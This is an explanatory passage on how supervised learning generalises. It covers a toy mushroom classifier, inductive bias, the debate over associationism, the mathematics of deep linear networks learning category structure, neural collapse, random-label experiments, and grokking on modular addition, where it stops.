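# How supervised learning generalises, and what that means for decisions made from observed data

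## Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts a model until its outputs match the correct answers, called labels, that accompany a set of examples. A label may be a category, such as "cat" or "not cat" for a photograph, or a quantity, such as the price of a house. Developers already have the answers for the training examples, so they want the model to give good answers on cases outside the training set. Its performance on those cases is called generalisation. Spam filters and image classifiers learn this way, as do large language models in the first and longest stage of their training.

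In brief, a model trained on labelled examples generalises by sorting cases into groups, linking each group to a property or an outcome, and treating a new case as another member of the group it falls into. Researchers disagree about how much this description leaves out, and about how far such a model can help someone decide what to do.

### A mushroom classifier

Suppose a collector notes three features of every mushroom she finds: the colour of the gills, whether the stem has a ring, and whether the mushroom grew on soil or on wood. An expert labels four of them. (The data are invented and no guide to foraging.)

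| Mushroom | Gills | Ring | Grew on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | white | yes | soil | poisonous |
| B | white | yes | wood | poisonous |
| C | dark | no | soil | edible |
| D | dark | no | wood | edible |

These four rows are the training set. A very simple model turns each feature into a number: +1 for white gills and −1 for dark ones, +1 for a ring and −1 for none, +1 for wood and −1 for soil. It multiplies each number by an adjustable weight and adds up the results:

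z = w₁ × gills + w₂ × ring + w₃ × habitat

The model then converts the sum z into a probability that the mushroom is poisonous, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A sum of zero gives a probability of one half, a large positive sum gives a probability near one, and a large negative sum gives a probability near zero. All three weights start at zero, so the model at first gives every mushroom a 50 per cent probability of being poisonous.

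Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 90 per cent, 0.69 for 50 per cent and 2.30 for 10 per cent, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The training loss is the average over the four mushrooms.

Gradient descent lowers the loss. For each weight, the program works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small way in the direction that reduces the loss. At the start, raising either the gill weight or the ring weight improves the answer on all four mushrooms. Raising the habitat weight helps on B and C but hurts equally on A and D, so that weight doesn't change. After one step of size one, the gill and ring weights are both 0.5. The model now gives A and B a 73 per cent chance of being poisonous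 and C and D a 27 per cent chance, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. A second step reduces it to 0.19.

Deep neural networks learn by the same procedure on a far larger scale. They pass the input through many layers of simple units, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the right direction for all the weights at once. In *The New Associationism*, a philosophical paper on what AI implies about human learning, Rothschild (2026) stresses that the feedback is local, because the program scores the model on one input and one answer at a time, never on a whole theory of the subject. He argues that the success of such piecemeal correction on so many tasks is a discovery about the tasks.

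A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will predict the labels of new mushrooms correctly. A lookup table that stored the four answers would have zero training loss but couldn't predict the label of a fifth mushroom. The collector therefore keeps some labelled mushrooms out of training and tests the finished model on them.

### Representation, grouping and linking

The model computes an internal number, z, from the features and uses it to produce the answer. After the first step, z is 1 for both mushroom A and mushroom B, although one grew on soil and the other on wood. A model's representation of an input is the pattern of internal numbers that encodes it. Here the pattern is a single number, but in a deep network it may be thousands. Grouping means giving different inputs similar representations, as the model has done with A and B. The other half of the process is linking representations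 to labels, and this model has learned to link a positive z to the label "poisonous".

When a model groups examples together, whatever it learns next about one member applies to the rest. Say the collector cuts mushroom A open and sees the flesh turn blue. She adds a second output to the model, computed from z through a new weight, and trains it on that one observation. The model now makes the same forecast for B, which nobody has cut, because A and B have the same value of z. This grouping produces a correct forecast if B also turns blue and an error if it stays white.

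In large networks the groups can be much more abstract. The clearest evidence comes from image networks, where early layers respond to edges and textures and later layers respond to parts of objects. Rothschild adds that it is less clear whether other kinds of network build representations in this orderly way.

### Why the examples never settle the answer

Mushroom E has white gills and no ring, and grew on soil. The rules "white gills mean poisonous" and "a ring means poisonous" both fit the training set perfectly, but the first classes E as poisonous and the second does not. The model's gill and ring weights have grown equally during training, so their effects cancel for E, and the model gives it a probability of exactly 50 per cent of being poisonous however long training continues.

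The difficulty goes beyond these two rules. Three yes-or-no features make eight possible kinds of mushroom. The expert has labelled four, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the other four. Each way gives a different rule that agrees with every training example. Eight of these rules classify E as poisonous and eight as edible. Labelling E would eliminate eight rules, but the remaining eight would still split evenly on each of the other three unlabelled kinds. Labelling every kind is impractical when there are many features. Thirty yes-or-no features make more than a billion kinds, so nearly every mushroom a collector found would be of a kind not yet labelled.

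The learner must therefore use something other than the examples to choose between generalisations, and this is called inductive bias. In a 1995 journal survey, Gordon and Desjardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another "other than strict consistency with the instances". Bias in this sense is not a flaw, since a learner without one would have no answer for E.

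Even the choice of units can introduce a bias. Suppose the collector codes gill colour as +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, and changes nothing else. The gill weight now changes twice as fast as the ring weight, and each unit of it counts double. After one step the model gives E an 82 per cent chance of being poisonous. The model still fits all four training mushrooms and the evidence is the same as before, so the choice of units decided the prediction for E. Other biases are more deliberate. Some methods penalise complicated rules, and some copy the label of the nearest known case. A network's design can also introduce a bias. A convolutional network, for many years the standard type for images, must process every small patch of a picture in the same way. Rothschild credits that constraint with making visual recognition feasible to learn.

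A learner that puts E with the mushrooms it most resembles still has to treat some predicates as more important than others. This follows from a theorem that the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. The theorem implies that if every possible predicate counts equally, a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. It is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Andersen's story.

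If similarity is measured by counting shared predicates, every pair of objects is equally similar. A predicate is anything that is either true or false of each object, so over three mushrooms, A, B and C, each predicate picks out one of eight sets: none of them, A alone, B alone, C alone, A and B, A and C, B and C, or all three. A and B are together in two of these sets, the pair AB and the full set. A and C are also together in two, as are B and C. By this count, two poisonous mushrooms are no more alike than a poisonous one and an edible one. With n objects there are 2ⁿ sets, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

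Some of these predicates seem more natural than others. "Has white gills" picks out A and B, and "grew on soil" picks out A and C, but picking out B and C takes something like "has white gills if and only if it grew on wood", which no collector would write down. Discounting that predicate means preferring some predicates to others, and that preference is an inductive bias. No single set of preferences is correct. The psychologist Douglas Medin and two colleagues observed in 1993 that a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes carry enough weight.

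The labels partly determine which features the model relies on. Training raised the weights of gills and ring because both correlated with the label, and left the weight of habitat at zero because habitat did not. The labels gave no reason to prefer gills over ring or ring over gills, so the learner's bias determined the choice between them.

### Text that supplies its own labels

Expert labels are slow and expensive to produce. Language models can be trained without annotators because the labels come from the text itself. A program splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from those before it. The label is the token that came next. If each word is one token, the sentence "White gills often mean the mushroom is poisonous" yields seven examples. The last has the first seven words as its input and "poisonous" as its label. If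 the model gave "poisonous" a probability of 10 per cent, the loss is 2.30, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Next-token prediction is therefore supervised learning, with a label, a loss and the same procedure for reducing the loss.

Rothschild orders problems by how readily they fit supervised learning. Photographs that people have labelled by hand fit most readily. Text comes next, since extracting the labels takes almost no work. Image generators fit less readily. Developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and train the network to predict the noise. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture is left. The least natural fit is temporal difference learning, a method for games. A game of chess gives only a win or a loss at the end, so the program trains the model to predict how promising each position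 is, using the model's own estimate from a few moves later as the target. Rothschild concedes that a determined person can describe almost any problem as supervised learning, but he claims that these particular descriptions led to systems that learned. He notes that other attempts fail. For example, he writes that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of bodies that obey them.

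Developers of current frontier language models train them with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward and is never shown the correct action. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning, Patel cited models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence of what the combination can do. Reward can favour an answer that no person ever wrote down, which a loss computed on human text cannot do. Findings about purely supervised models may well hold for these systems too, but they need to be checked on them.

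### The dispute over association

Associationism is the old view that minds learn by linking things that occur together and adjusting those links with experience, as Pavlov's dog came to connect the bell with food. Supervised learning closely resembles this, and critics of neural networks long considered the resemblance damning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that learning in such networks is "a sort of statistical modeling" and that the networks lack the structure found in thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, which they explained by supposing that the two thoughts are made of the same parts. Likewise, anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can infer P from "P and Q". A network that merely associates one whole state with another need not have both abilities in either case.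 It could learn the longer inference without the shorter one, or its ability to draw an inference could depend on something irrelevant, such as the day it learned the premises. Human minds do not have such gaps, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that they are not associative networks.

The charge that networks only recognise patterns came later. In *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), Carruthers likewise took thoughts to be built of parts that other thoughts can share. He described the successes of networks as "mostly being confined to various forms of pattern recognition", in a sentence that Rothschild quotes against him. He also thought there were principled reasons why networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example.

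Rothschild answers by separating the training of a model from its later use. Training is slow, gradual and driven by error, and the procedure is much the same for pictures, text and games, which is how associationists always described learning. But when the trained model works through a long problem step by step, its weights do not change, and what it does looks to Rothschild far more like reasoning than like conditioning. His claim for associationism is only that an associative process has built something that is not associative. The networks also depend on designs that no associationist foresaw, and their success leaves open how much structure human learners are born with.

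The argument refutes Carruthers's claim as he stated it, since systems trained in this way now do much that he thought out of reach. It is weaker against Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network could implement a structured, rule-following machine but asked what would ensure that it did. Rothschild infers reasoning largely from performance, and a system can perform well on most problems and still have odd gaps on the rest. Experiments would have to settle whether training on enough examples closes those gaps. Some of his best cases, including chess and Go, also depend on reinforcement learning for their strength, so they cannot show what supervised learning achieves alone.

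Sutton raises a different objection, telling Patel that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature." Infants wave their hands about and see what follows, with no one supplying the correct movement, and squirrels learn without schooling. In his view, animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and the imitation found in human culture is a small addition to this. Rothschild grants that labelled training sets don't occur in nature, but replies that brains may construct supervised problems out of experience. On one influential theory, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, and the input that arrives next serves as the label. Dopamine signals in mammals also track errors in predicted reward, much as temporal difference learning requires. Rothschild calls this evidence suggestive, and it is not conclusive.

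Animal learning and supervised learning are more alike than the slogan implies, because Sutton himself counts prediction among the basic processes of animal learning. They still differ in the source of the correction. An animal's prediction is corrected by what happens in the world, while a language model's prediction in training is corrected by what a person wrote next. Sutton thinks this makes the language model a mimic of beings who have a model of the world, without one of its own. Patel countered that predicting so much text would require such a model.

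Three questions follow. What do trained networks group together, and which properties do they link to those groups? When can a model that predicts an outcome well also guide the choice of an action, given that some third factor may have influenced both what people did and the outcome? What can and can't a model learn by copying people?

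## The mathematics of how groups form and properties spread

The mushroom classifier began with features that a collector had chosen, so mushrooms with the same gills and ring had similar inputs before training started. A network can also group items whose inputs have nothing in common, using only the properties the items share. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved the equations for such a network exactly, partly to explain why children usually tell animals from plants before they tell birds from fish. Their solution gives the order in which the network forms its groups and how far a new fact about one item spreads to the others.

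### A network with two layers of weights

The network learns to list an item's properties when given its name. There are four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven properties. All four items grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

The input x is a list of four numbers, with a 1 in the place that stands for the current item and 0 everywhere else. Nothing in this code makes a canary more like a salmon than like an oak. The label y is a list of seven numbers, 1 for each property the item has and 0 for each it lacks. Between input and output sits a hidden layer h, whose numbers are the network's representation of the item. Two weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of adjustable numbers, connect the layers:

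h = W₁x  and  ŷ = W₂h

where ŷ is the network's prediction of y. W₁ has one column for each item, and presenting the canary simply copies out the canary's column, so that column is the canary's representation. W₂ has one row for each property. To predict whether the canary flies, the network multiplies the canary's column by the "flies" row, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product of the two lists, and it is large when they point in the same direction.

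Such a network is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds. An ordinary deep network also passes the numbers in each layer through a curved or kinked function. Two linear layers can't compute anything that one couldn't, because the product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

Training uses gradient descent on the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between y and ŷ. After each example, for every property that the network under-predicted, gradient descent shifts the property's row towards the item's representation and the representation towards the row. Over-predicted properties produce the opposite shifts. The representations of the canary and the salmon both shift towards the "moves" row, so they end up close together even though the two inputs were unrelated.

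### Splitting the data into modes

If each step is small, no single example has much influence and the average statistics of the data drive learning. The statistic that matters is the input-output correlation matrix Σ, a table of seven rows and four columns that records how strongly each property goes with each item. For this example it can be taken as the table of ones and zeros described above, since a constant factor would change the timing but not the order of events. Averaged over many examples, the weights then change at these rates:

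τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)
τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here t counts passes through the training set, and the raised T swaps a table's rows and columns. The constant τ equals 1/(Pλ), where P is the number of examples and λ is the learning rate, the size of each step. The term in brackets is the remaining error, the gap between the associations in the data and those in the network. In each equation the weights of the other layer multiply that error, so neither layer can learn much while the other's weights are close to zero.

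To solve these equations, Saxe and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a mode, which links a set of items to a set of properties. The list v gives every item a score, the list u gives every property a score, and the singular value s measures the strength of the pattern. Each mode adds s times the item's score times the property's score to a cell of the table. As a vector, each list has length one. The v lists of different modes are at right angles to each other, and so are the u lists, so no two modes capture the same pattern.

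The table gives the four modes of the example. Saxe and colleagues used the same data in a simulation, but the numbers here are calculated from their formulas. The last two columns use a learning-time formula explained below.

| Mode | Item scores (v) | Main properties (u) | s² | Deep network learns it by | Shallow network learns it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | all four equal | grows | 7 | 2.1 τ | 5.6 τ |
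| Animal or plant | canary and salmon positive, oak and rose negative | moves positive, roots negative | 3 | 3.0 τ | 5.2 τ |
| Canary or salmon | canary positive, salmon negative | flies positive, swims negative | 1 | 4.6 τ | 4.6 τ |
| Oak or rose | oak positive, rose negative | bark positive, petals negative | 1 | 4.6 τ | 4.6 τ |

The squared singular values add up to 12, the number of ones in the data, so the first mode accounts for seven twelfths of the total and the second for a quarter. A network with only the first mode would predict each property's average over the four items, whichever item it was given: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving and 0.25 for flying. The second mode replaces these with separate averages for animals and plants, so the predictions for both animals become 1 for moving, 0.5 for flying and 0 for roots. The last two modes add what is particular to each item. At every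 stage, the network predicts an item's properties as the averages over the narrowest group it has learned that includes the item.

The scores also measure how typical an item is of its category. A sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin because it shares more properties with other birds. Earlier definitions of typicality required deciding which properties counted, which depended on already knowing which items were birds. In the decomposition, neither has to be decided first, because the network finds the item scores and property scores together. An item's score is a weighted sum of its properties, with the property scores as weights, and a property's score is a weighted sum over the items, with the item scores as weights.

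### The order in which groups form

When the initial weights are small and random, each mode grows almost independently of the rest. Its strength in the network, a, is the product of its strength in the first layer and its strength in the second. When the two are equal,

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is proportional to a, so it is very slow at first. It then accelerates, and it levels off as a approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, and a mode that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of its final value after a time of about

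t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With ε = 0.01 this gives the times in the table. The network learns the living-things mode first, then the split between animals and plants, and finally the splits within each kind.

A shallow network, with one weight matrix running straight from items to properties, behaves differently because it has no second layer to multiply the error. The strength b of each mode follows τ db/dt = s − b. It rises fastest at the start, then slows smoothly, coming within ε of s after a time of τ ln(s/ε). All modes reach any given fraction of their final strength, such as half, at the same time. The broad modes take slightly longer to come within 0.01 of their targets only because they have further to go. A shallow network therefore has no stage at which it separates animals from plants but still confuses canaries with salmon.

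The deep network's steps look sharper when the initial weights are smaller. Reducing ε lengthens the wait before each rise but not the rise itself, so each rise takes up a smaller share of training.

Learning in stages also produces temporary false predictions. The first two modes each add up to 0.25 to the prediction that a salmon can fly, and the third subtracts 0.5. If the modes arrived one at a time, the prediction would rise to 0.5 before falling to zero. With ε = 0.01 the modes overlap, and by the same arithmetic the prediction peaks at about 0.3, near 1.8 τ, even though no salmon in the data flies. The total error still falls throughout, because treating salmon as average animals improves more predictions than it worsens. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children who say that worms have bones, which they couldn't have learned from observing worms. The comparison weakens one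 old argument against associationism, that a learner which only corrects its errors should approach every fact steadily.

Saxe and colleagues prove that the broad-before-narrow order extends beyond four items to data generated by a branching tree, in which each property starts at the root as present or absent and has a small chance of flipping along every branch. Finer distinctions in such data have smaller singular values, so the network learns them later. Breadth matters only because broader distinctions usually have larger singular values. If the members of a broad group have opposite properties, so that their overlap is negative, the narrower distinction can have the larger singular value and be learned first. Saxe and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why people find "bird" easier to learn and use than either "animal" or "robin".

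Some groups are too weak to form at all. Suppose that a category of K₁ items and K₂ properties lies hidden in a data set of N₁ items and N₂ properties. Each of the category's properties occurs with probability p in its members, and everything else occurs with the lower probability q. Saxe and colleagues show that learning depends on a single number, which they call coherence:

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

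If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. For example, if p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the first factor equals 1. In a data set of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category of 40 items and 40 properties then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category with 35 of each has a coherence of 0.97, so the network doesn't learn it, even though p and q are the same. More examples of a faint pattern can therefore make it learnable.

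### How far a new fact spreads

Suppose the trained network now learns that canaries have some new property, such as a particular enzyme. As in the example of the mushroom's blue flesh, Saxe and colleagues add an output for the property and train only the weights that run to it from the hidden layer. The new weights settle on a rescaled copy of the canary's representation. For any other item j, the network's prediction is then

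(h_canary · h_j) / (h_canary · h_canary)

which is the dot product of the two representations divided by the canary's squared length. The canary itself scores 1.

An item's coordinate along each mode is its score v multiplied by the square root of the strength the mode has reached. After full training, the canary's squared length is 0.66 from the living-things mode, 0.43 from the animal-plant mode and 0.50 from the canary-salmon mode, or 1.59 in total. The salmon's coordinates match the canary's on the first two modes and have the opposite sign on the third, so their overlap is 0.66 + 0.43 − 0.50 = 0.59, and the salmon gets 0.59/1.59, or 37 per cent, of the new property. The oak's coordinate matches the canary's only on the first mode and has the opposite sign on the second, so their overlap is 0.66 − 0.43 = 0.23, and the oak gets 14 per cent. The next table repeats this calculation for earlier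 stages of training, assuming that each mode is complete before the next begins.

| Modes learned so far | Spread to salmon | Spread to oak and rose |
|---|---|---|
| Living things only | 100% | 100% |
| Also animal or plant | 100% | 21% |
| All four | 37% | 14% |

A new property taught about the canary spreads to every item if it is taught early in training, only to animals if it is taught later, and hardly beyond the canary if it is taught later still. Children's inferences also narrow with age. Young children will extend "warm-blooded" from a canary to distantly related things, while older children extend it only to closer relatives. In this model, all of the spread comes from the shared hidden layer. A shallow network with the same inputs would not spread the property to any other item, because the new weight would run from the canary's own input, which is zero for everything else.

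The percentages are lower than a count of shared properties would suggest. The salmon has two of the canary's three properties and the oak has one, which would give 67 and 33 per cent. They are lower because a new fact spreads according to the items' hidden-layer representations, which carry each mode at strength √s, while the output carries it at its full strength s. Broad modes therefore dominate the representations less than they dominate the network's answers.

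The same logic applies in reverse. If we tell the network only that an unfamiliar thing, a "blick", can move, it predicts the blick's other properties from how close their rows in W₂ are to the "moves" row. The corresponding formula gives 0.79 for growing, 0.50 for flying, 0.50 for swimming and −0.21 for having roots. (Outputs are unrestricted numbers, so they can fall below zero.) From one observation, the network has grouped the blick with the animals and attributed the group's properties to it.

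These figures depend on how the network started. Another network could keep the four items at right angles to one another in its hidden layer and use Σ itself as its second matrix. It would answer all 28 questions correctly, as the first network does, but the dot product of any two items' representations would be zero, so a new fact about the canary would not spread to the other items. The inductive bias that favours the first network comes from small initial weights, which lead gradient descent close to the solution with the smallest weights overall. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, two networks that started from different small weights ended with nearly identical patterns of similarity between items, while two that started from large weights reached the same outputs with different patterns.

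Theorists now treat this as a general division between "rich" training, in which representations change to fit the task, and "lazy" training, in which they barely move. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, illustrates the division with a network of 200 hidden units trained to copy one with three. When the network's output was scaled by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target units. With a scale of 30, the error still fell but the weights hardly changed, so a network can reduce its error without forming new groups.

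### From properties to words

In next-token prediction, words take the place of items, and contexts, each being the text so far, take the place of properties. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, build a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. A cell holds 1 if the word follows that context at least once in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries, so that a context that allows almost any word carries little information. The singular value decomposition of this centred table yields modes as before, and each mode, which they call a concept, links a set of words to a set of contexts.

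The example of the four living things also works with contexts and the words that can follow them. Canary and salmon can follow "An organism that can move is a", and all four words can follow "An organism that grows is a". Subtracting the column averages removes the second context, because it doesn't distinguish between the words, and this also removes the living-things mode. The other three modes keep their singular values, so the strongest remaining concept is the contrast between animals and plants. In a larger example of this kind, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that the first concept separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals.

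Although the language model never builds the table, training pushes its representations of words and contexts towards the table's factors, according to a theoretical result that Zhao and Thrampoulidis rely on. Words that follow the same contexts end up with similar representations, as the canary and salmon did through the properties they shared. A single concept often has no meaning that a person could name, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis find recognisable categories in combinations of signs on a few strong concepts. In their example, the right sign on one concept picks out animals, adding a second narrows the set to mammals, and a third narrows it to the cat family.

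This theory differs substantially from real language models. It lets the training procedure choose every context's representation freely, whereas a real model has to compute it from the words in the context. It also assumes that each representation has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, which is more than large models use. The theory uses the centred table in place of the quantity that training approaches, a substitution that Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove only for symmetric cases and otherwise support with experiments. Their claim that models learn stronger concepts first relies on Saxe's formula, which applies to squared error, whereas language models train on the logarithmic loss. The theory is best read as an explanation of why word statistics contain usable groups, and it does not predict when any particular model will learn them.

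### When every context has only one label

The word-context account relies on contexts that share possible next words. Short contexts do, since many words can follow "the". But a context of several thousand words will almost certainly occur only once in the training text, with one next word. Its label is then one-hot, meaning it gives all the probability to that word. Two long contexts with different next words have no label in common, however similar their meanings are.

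If every label is one-hot and equally frequent, all the non-zero singular values of the centred table are equal. The table therefore has no strong or weak modes, and the labels do not favour broad groups over narrow ones. Theory predicts neural collapse in this case, which Papyan and colleagues reported in 2020 in classifiers trained well past the point where they fit their data. In the final hidden layer, the representations of all examples of a class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs.

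Neural collapse is the limiting case of grouping by label. With eight classes, the dot product between two class points, divided by the squared length of one of them, is −1/7. Under the spreading rule, a new property taught to a collapsed network about one car would reach every other car at 100 per cent and every other class at −14 per cent. Trucks would be treated exactly like dogs, because the network would have kept the labelled groups but lost all the relations between them.

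Language models retain those relations. After "Mary broke the", they favour words for rigid, medium-sized objects. In *Structure Before Collapse* (June 2026), Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis asked how such groups can arise when the labels provide no link between contexts. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on three invented languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs consisted of a unique identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant of a shape such as "small circle". The label was one of eight combinations of colour and shape, such as "red circle". As labels, "red circle" and "red square" were as unrelated as "red circle" and "blue star".

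The researchers measured how similar the network's representations were for every pair of inputs, and compared the results with two templates. One template counted the colours and shapes that two inputs shared, and the other recorded only whether they had the same label. Early in training, similarities followed the shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some networks. In the largest network, this pattern was clear after 30 passes through the data, but by 10,000 passes it had faded and the similarities had moved towards the label-only template. The largest networks showed the early structure most strongly and also went furthest towards collapse, so a shortage of capacity can't have produced the groups. The early pattern remained when the researchers left out all pairs with the same label.

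A second language had simple sentences in which the classes of the subject and verb together determined the class of the object. In a third, a bracketed tree structure determined which earlier word controlled the last one. In both, structure based on shared categories again appeared early and then weakened, though less completely than in the first language. In the third, narrow networks kept much of it to the end.

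Zhao and colleagues trace the early groups to the inputs. Each whole input has a single label, but the word "dark red" occurs with four labels, and "light red" occurs with the same four. Groups can form around these words before the network learns to separate whole inputs. To analyse this mathematically, they built a much simpler model that adds the words' vectors and rescales the sum to a fixed length. Under certain assumptions about the initial weights, they prove that the first training step moves similarities towards the shared attributes, and that any solution with the lowest possible loss has the collapsed form. Without the rescaling, the model ends in the attribute-based arrangement, so whether the groups last depends on this design detail as well as on the data.

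This result complements Saxe's, in which the inputs were unrelated and the network of living things formed groups from properties shared in the labels. In the colour-and-shape language, the labels were unrelated and the groups came from shared parts of the inputs. Real text has both kinds of sharing. How long groups based on shared inputs last in a large language model is unknown. The experiments repeated a small data set thousands of times, while developers usually train language models on mostly fresh text and stop much earlier. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work whether such models ever get past the early phase. They also note that the short contexts at the start of each text still allow many next words, and that these contexts might help to build the groups that longer contexts use.

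### What the theory leaves out

Saxe's equations describe linear networks, and linearity limits what a network can represent as well as how it learns. A linear network given the collector's mushroom features could never represent "white gills if and only if it grew on wood", however many layers it had. Saxe and colleagues write that their model captures very little of human knowledge about meaning. They list working out causal structure, understanding other minds, and tracking who did what to whom among the things it leaves out. An earlier simulation by Rogers and McClelland suggests that the order of learning carries over to non-linear networks. Their network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual items last. This was one small network trained on a toy data set, so it doesn't show how far the resemblance extends.

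The exact solution also assumes that inputs are uncorrelated. Photographs of a canary and a sparrow share colours and outlines before any learning, and such overlaps can group items for reasons unrelated to the labelled properties. When inputs are correlated, the modes no longer grow independently, and the simple formula for learning times fails.

The theory does not cover distribution shift, because every new fact in it concerns an item or a property already in the training data. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a non-linear recurrent network, one that feeds its own state back into itself, on cases from outside its training set. It had to predict the next step of a ten-number signal that noisily encoded a process with three variables. Without a narrow intermediate layer, the network learned the training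 signals but failed on rotated versions of the same processes and on processes absent from its training. Adding the layer made both kinds of generalisation possible. The benefit increased with the layer's width until the width reached ten, the size of the input, but the network still used only about three of the layer's dimensions. A compact shared representation was necessary in this design but may not be in others, and Rajpal and Goodman cite work in which networks generalised without compressing their inputs.

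Simon and colleagues regard several parts of this picture as well established. The mathematics of deep linear networks is solved for suitable initial weights and uncorrelated inputs, and repeated analyses have found that such networks learn strong components of a task before weak ones. Small initial weights and greater depth both strengthen that tendency. Theorists widely accept that very wide networks can form new representations if the weights are scaled correctly. Simon and colleagues also treat neural collapse as a reliable regularity, and later theory has derived it for the logarithmic loss combined with a mild penalty on large weights. They argue that a full theory is on its way, so the gaps they concede carry some weight. For non-linear networks, theorists have solved only separate special cases, with no common framework, and researchers still dispute what should count as learning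 a feature.

Saxe's solution also requires a network that starts with almost no knowledge, so it does not apply to fine-tuning. When a network already contains strong associations, its two layers may start out unequal and its modes may interfere, so learning can proceed quite differently. Recent evidence cited by Simon and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy training. If so, similarities already present in the model would largely determine where the effects of new training spread. This is relevant to experiments in which narrow fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour broadly.

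## Training experiments on which groups and links networks learn

Researchers who build their own training set know every pattern in it, so they can check which ones a network has learned. An influential early experiment used a training set whose labels had no pattern.

### Fitting random labels

Classical theory explained generalisation by limits on what a model can fit. If a model is too simple to fit arbitrary labels, then a good fit to the training set is evidence that the labels follow a real pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image networks are limited in this way. They gave a random label to every training photograph in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

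A network of about 1.6 million weights, trained with the true labels, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training photographs and 86 per cent on new ones. Trained with random labels and the same settings, it again reached 100 per cent on the training photographs but only 9.8 per cent on new ones, about what guessing would give. A larger network fitted 95 per cent of the random labels on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted labels attached to pure noise, and began to do so sooner than with photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs in the same category.

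*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) rejects the defence of the classical account that such a network, despite its many weights, can in effect express only simple rules, because a network limited in this way would have failed to fit the random labels during training. The techniques that developers use to discourage memorising don't explain the result either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two of them, weight decay (a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights) and random cropping of the pictures, accuracy on new photographs fell only from 89 to 86 per cent.

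The experiment is compatible with a learner that prefers simple rules and memorises when no simple rule fits. A network can also learn a general pattern and memorise exceptions at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted every label and still predicted the labels of new photographs better than chance, though their errors on new photographs rose steadily as the share of random labels grew.

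Networks trained on random labels still learn something about the photographs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes training networks on random labels and then fine-tuning them on new pictures. The initial training helped when the early layers had adapted to regularities in the pictures, but hurt when the later layers had become too specialised to the random labels.

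### Adding on a clock

Studies of modular addition have given researchers a clearer view of what a network does internally when it generalises, which the results above do not reveal. Modular addition wraps round, as hours do, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on such tasks could fit their training set perfectly, fail on new questions for a long time, and then quite suddenly answer nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this grokking.

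In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the procedure that one such network had learned. Their one-layer transformer added numbers modulo 113, so sums wrapped round at 113 instead of 12. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. As with the canary and the salmon, each number had its own input, so nothing marked 8 as close to 9. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100 per cent, but accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data before rising to nearly 100 per cent.

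The trained network adds by rotation. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, then combines them with the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° cos 150° − sin 270° sin 150° = 0.5
sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° cos 150° + cos 270° sin 150° = 0.87

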